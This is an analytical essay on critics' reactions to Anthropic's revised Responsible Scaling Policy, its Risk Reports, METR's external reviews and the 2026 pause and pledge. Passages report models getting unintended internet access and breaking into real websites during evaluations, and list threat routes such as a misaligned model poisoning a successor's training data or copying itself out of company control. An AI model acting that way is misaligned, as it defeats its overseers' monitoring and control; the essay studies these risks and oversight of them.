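The timing also invites suspicion, because the revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the cutoff date for the models covered by the next Risk Report. The forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that, according to this report, capabilities had grown faster than linearly but had not met the policy's definition of a doubling. Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, also highlights an unreleased system called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with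 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. It is unclear whether the same evidence would have met the wording of version 3.1.

Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He was more worried about the habit of revising thresholds. He expected Anthropic, or any other leading developer, to change or get around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act if a model was obviously dangerous without technically crossing one. But he wanted it to be much harder to change the rules, especially when a decision is pending, because the point of if-then commitments was to agree on the rules in advance.

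He objected more specifically to version 3.3, in which Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier text covered AI that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new text covers AI that can substitute for the scarce experts such a project needs. To meet this threshold, a model must enable a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes to complete the whole project without one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have had to recruit.

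Anthropic said the new threshold better matched the threat it was concerned about. The threshold is lower in that damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, but it is also narrower, because a model might help a team a great deal and still not meet it if it can't replace a specialist. Mowshowitz accepted the scenario as a reasonable main concern but worried about considering only that route to a weapon.

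### Whether the new documents could be empty

Since version 3.0, outsiders have relied largely on Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap to see whether Anthropic is managing its risks. A company could meet the requirement to publish them with very little effort. Karnofsky raised this objection himself and largely conceded it, writing that the policy "doesn't force us to make either one good", but he thought that was all right. He expected such policies to work mainly through employees who took them seriously, and he thought Anthropic's first Risk Report and Roadmap were good.

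Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. GovAI made a similar point about the Roadmap, for which Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for those goals, which would be easier to check than its intentions. Version 3.4 includes no such minimum.

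The early evidence on the Roadmap is mixed. On 2 April, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals by launching its "moonshot" research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Starting a project is a fairly undemanding goal, and meeting two goals in five weeks suggests that at least some of the first set were easy. But Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out, and it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

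The Risk Reports have been more substantial. The second, published in August, was 186 pages long and contained some embarrassing disclosures. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered a large body of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic revised its February assessment of that risk for the worse and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

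Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but now wrote that he had been wrong. He was impressed that Anthropic had revealed so much it "did not have to disclose". This praise is slightly generous, because the policy requires each report to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous one. But outsiders would have been unlikely to discover the gap if Anthropic had left it out, so the disclosure is still good evidence that the reports are not a formality.

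The same disclosure shows that a detailed report can be wrong: when Anthropic published its February assessment, the gap had been open for about nine months and the company hadn't noticed it. Mowshowitz raised a similar problem with the August report's claim that monitoring would probably catch a seriously misaligned model. Models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and broke into real websites on three occasions, but Anthropic found this only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. He accepted many of the report's conclusions about current models but thought several of the arguments were too weak to support them.

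He also rejected the claim that the report's threat modelling was sufficient. The report lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of a later model or copying itself out of the company's control. He argued that showing these eight are unlikely is only weak evidence that unlisted dangers are unlikely too, because Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind.

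### When outside review is compulsory

An outside reviewer could catch some of these weaknesses, but the policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only when both of these conditions hold:

1. The report covers a highly capable model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold for automated AI research.
2. The report is "significantly redacted". Its public version must omit information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone reading only that version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the LTBT can make this judgement.

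A model could therefore help a team build a new biological weapon without triggering a compulsory review, no matter how much of the report Anthropic had redacted. A highly capable model would not trigger one either if the public report were complete enough. This second exception is easier to defend because any competent outsider could then review the argument without Anthropic's permission.

If both conditions hold, the rules are fairly demanding. Reviewers must understand how evaluations can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. They receive everything Anthropic can lawfully share within a week of the report going to the board and the LTBT. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Apart from confidential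 information, they may publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. But the review may come too late to influence the decision it examines, because Anthropic says only that it will work towards having reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report.

Karnofsky said Anthropic did not make reviews compulsory from the start because external review was "both high-stakes and experimental, a tough combination", and he did not want the company to promise reviews and then find no suitable organisation available. He thought a later deadline would still push Anthropic to gain experience now and show potential reviewers that there would be demand for their work. Until then, the company would seek regular reviews voluntarily, beginning with the February report.

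GovAI had wanted Anthropic to commit to working with new review organisations, which would also give those organisations evidence of demand. A promise that takes effect at a distant threshold provides some evidence, but a definite date would be more useful to an organisation deciding whether to hire staff this year.

Karnofsky conceded that the trigger should ideally come somewhat earlier. He attributed its position partly to a lack of time and suggested that Anthropic might refine it in a later version, perhaps 3.1. The trigger's wording is still the same in version 3.4. The July revision also made the research threshold harder to cross, so compulsory review is, if anything, further off.

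### The LTBT's new powers and access to full reports

Since version 3.2, the LTBT has also been able to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, whatever the capabilities of the models it covers. The LTBT must now approve the reviewers, rather than only being consulted on them, and Anthropic must brief it regularly on training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses.

This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic controls when a review happens, because the chief executive can no longer prevent one that the LTBT wants. But the LTBT can request a private review, which the public might never see. The LTBT had not requested a review of the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and he thought it should at least request one next time.

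In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and to try to give a brief reason for each. The company said its previous report already met this standard, so the change made an existing practice a rule. The reasons may still be very general.

The same version narrowed access to the full reports inside the company. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now promises them only a minimally redacted version, and guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said that some information relevant to its risk assessments was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

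Security is a good reason for this, since every additional reader could leak the information or have their account hacked. But Anthropic also relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the full text. Two hundred people is still a large number of potential objectors. How well this check works depends on who they are, and the policy doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses them.

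Version 3.4 also allows several outside organisations to divide up a report, provided that each unredacted section goes to at least one of them. A biosecurity group could then examine the weapons chapter while another organisation reviewed the evidence on misalignment. This is a practical way to find enough expertise, but it could leave nobody outside the company responsible for judging the overall conclusion.

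### METR's reviews

In 2024, an Anthropic employee dismissed full third-party audits as "a fabricated option". A year later, METR published a review of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, after seeing redacted and unredacted drafts. It reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. METR assessed the February text and a revised draft separately, and expected Anthropic to release the revised draft in some form. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the revised draft generally presented its evidence clearly but that further analysis would improve it in places.

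METR's next review was much more critical. It covered the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model might automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but did not think the report had shown this.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the tests could no longer show how much more capable the model might be. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the most important question, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would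 have had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. It had no evidence of strong pressure in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. The survey's wording might also have encouraged reassuring answers, because the title mentioned ASL-4 and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

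One of the five never directly answered the question, so METR considered Anthropic's summary inaccurate. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up conversation.

METR also found a gap in the argument itself. A model that could not fully automate AI research might still speed it up dramatically. If AI systems could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction, progress might become dangerously fast. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

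On the February evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It was persuaded largely by its own evaluations and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use exists only after a release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a new model.

METR recommended a larger, neutrally worded survey that either included a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1% or let respondents give any percentage. It also suggested tracking measures that might show acceleration earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending. In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the company noticeably less confident in that rating, because its best task-based tests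 had also stopped being informative.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey summary, so it wrote an updated review that dropped its complaint about the summary. There is no known confirmation that Anthropic made the correction, and no known public reply to the broader criticisms. Anthropic had, however, answered METR's questions and given it private material, some of which strengthened the case that the risk was low.

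The process was also less independent than the policy promises for compulsory reviews. METR began on 6 March and published on 8 May, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive information but not block a review.

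METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic later had to revise its assessment because of the missing classifiers. METR might well have missed the gap even if it had reviewed those sections, because it worked mainly from material Anthropic supplied. A reviewer would probably need access to the systems themselves to discover that a safeguard was off when staff believed it was running.

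### Credit for the changes

If Anthropic made the survey correction, it would be a clear case of a named critic changing what the company published. The only changes to the RSP since version 3.0 that Anthropic has credited outsiders with prompting are the two clarifications in version 3.1, and it did so on its updates page, not in the policy's changelog. GovAI criticised the narrow trigger for external review at least six weeks before the LTBT gained the power to request a review, but Anthropic announced that power without saying what had prompted it. It also did not credit anyone outside the company for the duty to disclose redactions or the new weapons threshold.

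## What critics concluded after Anthropic's answers

When Karnofsky defended version 3.0, he asked readers to judge it on its merits and not to assume a change was bad because it loosened an earlier commitment. Several critics did so, and some came to prefer the new design. Hardly anyone said the explanations had made them trust Anthropic more, and some who agreed with dropping the old policy still held the broken promise against the company.

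### The design of version 3.0

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the analysis for GovAI, changed their minds most clearly. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. After studying the policy more closely, they took a more positive view overall.

They compared three things Anthropic could have done and preferred the third. It could have kept the pause commitment and honoured it, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause instead of pausing, but it would then have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly, explain why, and introduce other measures to compensate.

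The comparison makes version 3.0 look slightly better than it is. Anthropic can still justify continuing by arguing that its models add little to the danger, so the incentive that counted against the escape clause remains. The new policy does make that argument harder to use, because the board and the LTBT must approve the Risk Report if the decision to continue is based partly on that argument.

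Williams and Freund also liked that Risk Reports cover models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. No other leading developer did this in a structured way. They were reassured that Anthropic had not lowered its existing protections. That was true of the written policy, but in practice the biological-weapons classifiers had been missing from a large body of contractors' conversations since May 2025.

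They still saw a loss, because a pause would have been a credible warning that might have pushed others to act, and they did not expect a Risk Report admitting unacceptable risk to do the same. They were less worried than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Someone who had counted on a pause lost more from the change and could reasonably reject it.

Two commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also welcomed the new approach. One called it "a great approach" and said unilateral if-then commitments had turned out to be a bad one. This commenter had read Anthropic's explanation but not the policy, the Roadmap or the Risk Report, so the praise shows little more than that the explanation was persuasive.

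The other commenter had read the policy and approved of making commitments depend on what competitors do. But they noticed that although each Risk Report must weigh risks against benefits, nothing requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to base their decision on the result. The two officials could apparently go ahead even if the risks in the report outweighed the benefits. The commenter also found it hard to tell from the table of plans and recommendations what harm to expect if Anthropic carried out only its own plans, and asked whether the public would find out when the company delayed a model.

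A researcher known as davidad went further. He thought voluntary slowdowns had been a nice idea in 2024, when they might have led to an agreement between many countries, but that this was no longer plausible and racing was now the right move. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, endorsed the first part and admitted error more directly than most defenders of the change, writing, as Mowshowitz quotes him, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

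The forum commenter aysja read the same explanations and concluded that the new policy was less safe. If nobody can measure the risk well enough to agree on it, aysja argued, a company cannot know which of its actions are safe and so has reason to be more cautious, but Anthropic had responded to the difficulty of drawing red lines by giving them up. Karnofsky agreed that political support had weakened but thought the technical picture had improved somewhat. He expected the flexible policy to reduce risk more, so he did not accept that a stricter commitment is necessarily less reckless.

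### What METR's staff made of it

Chris Painter of METR gave *Time* a mixed assessment, which Mowshowitz quotes in part. Painter thought Anthropic was moving its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what the models could do. He saw this as further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. But he liked the emphasis on public risk reporting and on safety goals that outsiders could verify.

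He worried about "frog-boiling". Under the old policy, development was supposed to pause when a model gained a particular ability. Without that trigger, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic answered that its thresholds had not worked as alarms anyway. But the old policy at least led to a public announcement when the company put the ASL-3 protections in place. To notice a similar change in the Risk Reports, a reader has to compare one long document with the next. When Anthropic raised its estimate of one misalignment risk in August, a careful reader could see the increase, but it required no particular action.

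METR supported the reports but still criticized their contents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the staff survey in the first report provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk". It cited the survey's wording, its small sample, and earlier METR research showing that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. A larger survey alone would therefore not solve the problem.

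### Habryka on the end of if-then commitments

Habryka wrote that he appreciated Karnofsky's post a lot. He described it as a kind of reckoning with bad implicit promises and hoped it would make future dealings with Anthropic less adversarial. He thought abandoning the old policy was the right decision because it had been "obviously unworkable". But he considered the change a meaningful breach of a promise and thought people should hold the company accountable for it.

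These judgements are compatible, because a person who promises something impossible should stop pretending they will do it, and other people should still trust their next promise less. Habryka wanted Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but he didn't want the RSP to be its reason for stopping. He thought that would look as if the company had accidentally committed itself to leaving the race and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

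He drew a much broader conclusion in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he wrote, "If-then commitments are dead." About three years earlier, by his account, people working on AI safety had to choose between two strategies. One was to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and ask for laws that would slow it down immediately. The other was to ask companies and governments to agree to slow down later, if tests showed that a model had become dangerous. Most people chose the second, and he guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding went into it. Much of this went to organisations such as METR and Apollo to develop the tests.

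Habryka thought the strategy had failed because nobody had produced clear tests of dangerous capability and no company or country had made a commitment that lasted. He urged people to reconsider their careers and push for measures that take effect immediately, such as liability for harm caused by AI or a moratorium on building data centres.

Karnofsky drew a different lesson. He accepted that weak political support had made some of the RSP project's founding hopes look untenable, but thought the evidence counted even more heavily against demanding an immediate pause. He also thought that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards to match had "quite a significant impact on company behavior" and had made some regulation easier to pass.

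Habryka replied that he had meant any regulation that directly slows development, rather than an immediate pause. As examples, he cited the liability provisions in SB 1047, a Californian bill that never became law, and calls in Congress for a data-centre moratorium. He said he didn't know which policy possibilities Karnofsky had in mind. But he withdrew his suggestion that the RSP shaped most of Anthropic's safety work, and now estimated that it was responsible for perhaps 15–20% of it.

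Karnofsky has the better evidence on company behaviour. According to GovAI, eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to the RSP, and these frameworks helped form the basis of later regulation. Anthropic also put its promised ASL-3 protections in place because of a condition in the policy. Habryka has the stronger case on his own question, which was whether a dangerous test result would make anyone halt. A framework can improve a company's safeguards for years without doing that, and Karnofsky himself did not expect any leading developer to pause for long because of such a policy.

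Someone from METR answered Habryka's doubts about the purpose of evaluations, writing that the organisation's strategy was to keep finding out how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and to "aim to explain not persuade". That work remains useful even if no company has promised to act on the results. But the commenter conceded that METR might once have put more emphasis on conditional commitments.

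Another commenter told Habryka that his perspective on RSPs had "aged better than mine" and planned to write about how they themselves had been wrong, though they still disagreed with significant parts of his wider argument. The two had set out their views in an earlier post, probably *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue from soon after version 1.0 between a sceptic, apparently Habryka, and a more hopeful writer.

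The two speakers in that dialogue made similar predictions. Both described the policy as an IOU because Anthropic had yet to write the parts about the most dangerous models. The hopeful writer put the chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and fairly specific safeguards within two years, if no model triggered ASL-3 first, at about 60%. The sceptic roughly agreed but was much more worried about the other 40%, in which people would stop pressing Anthropic because of the policy and the promised tests and safeguards would never materialise. ASL-3 arrived before the two years were up, so the forecast was never tested. By then, Anthropic had published a weapons threshold for ASL-4 but no detailed account of the safeguards.

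They disagreed more about measurement. The hopeful writer thought people had a reasonable idea how to tell whether deploying a given model would be existentially dangerous, and expected good tests for ASL-3 and ASL-4 to be possible. The sceptic doubted that any benchmark would hold up against enormous commercial pressure and AI systems that might be hiding their intentions. Anthropic's later account of a "zone of ambiguity" fits the sceptic's view better, although the measurement problems so far have come mainly from tests that became too easy.

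### Trust in the company

Mowshowitz gave the fullest verdict on Anthropic's reliability. In his first post on version 3.0, he wrote that the company's experiment in restricting itself was over and that only statements of intent remained. He regretted this because he thought even loosely binding commitments had improved safety when Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter. In his second post, on the details, he wrote that he would normally pay closer attention to the exact wording of an RSP, but that this one was designed around flexibility. He still expected it to have some influence on what Anthropic did.

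Mowshowitz did not expect Anthropic to behave badly. Kaplan had said the company was committed to doing as well as its competitors, or better, if they were all openly handling catastrophic risk properly. Mowshowitz thought this was a poor standard, but predicted that Anthropic would choose to do much better than its least responsible rival. He gave it credit for standing up to the US Department of War earlier in the year, and said he had more hope for stands a company takes now than for those it promises to take later.

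Drake Thomas gave the most candid answer from inside the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, had asked when Anthropic decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, and whether it had told its staff. Thomas replied that nobody had formally settled how binding the commitments were. He admitted that Anthropic and many of its employees, including himself, had made them sound more ironclad than they were, and wrote that this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism".

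Mowshowitz thought the answer was about as good as the facts allowed, but it also gave critics a new objection. Thomas recalled that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, thirteen months before its release. In the meantime, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still had the old commitment in its opening sentence. The discussion didn't mean Anthropic had decided, and Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved the change only "very recently". But the public was still relying on a commitment that many employees knew might be dropped.

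Some critics lost trust in Anthropic because more than one of its assurances had failed. Ruben Bloom, a LessWrong user, recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. He wrote that after that assurance lapsed, the RSP became the reason to worry less, and now it no longer held either. The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger said he was slowly moving towards a darker view of the people running such companies. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter had stopped taking anything Anthropic published at face value, but was upset that people criticised it more harshly than OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously.

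Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting advanced AI development, wrote that he would probably have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the RSP. As far as he could recall, every AI company that promised to do something safe and expensive in the future had backed out. His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board. Yudkowsky asked people to remember that he had been right to call the RSP empty. In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, a reader willing to give him credit asked where he had said so beforehand. No clear example has turned up, so his general pessimism is better documented than this particular prediction.

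The table covers critics whose views are known at two dates. SaferAI's verdicts, described earlier, all predate version 3.0, so they cannot show whether the explanations changed its view.

| Critic | Earlier view | Later view | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Freund, GovAI | On first reading version 3.0: "rather negative" | By 17 March 2026: more positive | Their view of the design |
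| Habryka | Soon after version 1.0: a policy without real teeth | After version 3.0: right to abandon it, but a broken promise | Little, though he credited Karnofsky's candour |
| Lovely | In 2025: the dropped ASL-4 promise was "small potatoes" beside other companies' conduct | By 1 April 2026: self-regulation had always been "a farce" | His tone about reliability, which already worried him in 2025 |
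| Mowshowitz | On 1 April 2026: no commitments left, only intentions | After the August Risk Report: he had been wrong to doubt such reports | His view of one part of the design |

### The August pauses and the September pledge

Critics can judge Anthropic by its later actions as well as its explanations. On 31 August 2026 the company reported that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to pace frontier AI development and committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators embedded in the company. Several critics had said earlier what would change their minds. The comparison here uses those tests, not the critics' reactions to the news.

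Mowshowitz had set the most definite test. He would say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly", and he asked readers to remind him if he forgot. The August pause probably doesn't meet this test, because it covered only part of the company's training and lasted weeks, and its cost is unclear. But it is evidence against the cruder claim that Anthropic would never slow anything down once it had dropped the promise.

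The RSP apparently did not require the pause. Both duties to delay in version 3.4 apply only to highly capable models, and in August Anthropic did not think any of its models had crossed that threshold. The pause fits what a commenter familiar with the company wrote in February, that there was a decent chance Anthropic would pause or slow down significantly because it thought this wise, not because a policy required it. It also supports Karnofsky's belief that a company can act without a binding promise. A sceptic would reply that the people who chose to pause could choose differently next time, and outsiders would have no rule to cite.

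The forum commenter had wondered whether the public would hear about delays. In this case it did, because Anthropic itself disclosed the pause.

Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic's ability to rebuild trust would depend on whether it followed through on the new policy. So far it has a reasonable record on the parts that are easy to check, though none of these has yet required it to give up anything large. It published a second Risk Report within the six months the policy allows. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) records that staff sent the leadership the promised report on data retention on 29 March. It also keeps an archive of earlier goals, so readers can check whether it has quietly made one easier.

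Reporting delays may become a problem even when Anthropic follows its own timetable. The August Risk Report covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz said that a delay of about a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

Amodei's call came closer to answering a complaint about the company's public statements. Williams and Freund had argued that if the real problem was collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Mowshowitz had objected that a company cannot use a lack of public support for a slowdown as an excuse unless it has been loudly asking for that support. The September essay is the kind of statement they wanted, though it came more than six months after Anthropic used the political climate to justify dropping its promise.

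The offer to embed evaluators addresses a weakness of METR's reviews, which relied mainly on material that Anthropic supplied. The evaluators' value will depend on what they are allowed to see and whether they can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes.

The pledge came after version 3.4, the latest known version of the RSP, so Anthropic could drop the arrangement without revising the policy or asking the board to approve a new version. Yudkowsky had warned people not to treat an "uncashed promise" as evidence against his cynicism. By that standard, the August pause is stronger evidence than the pledge because Anthropic had already carried it out before announcing it.
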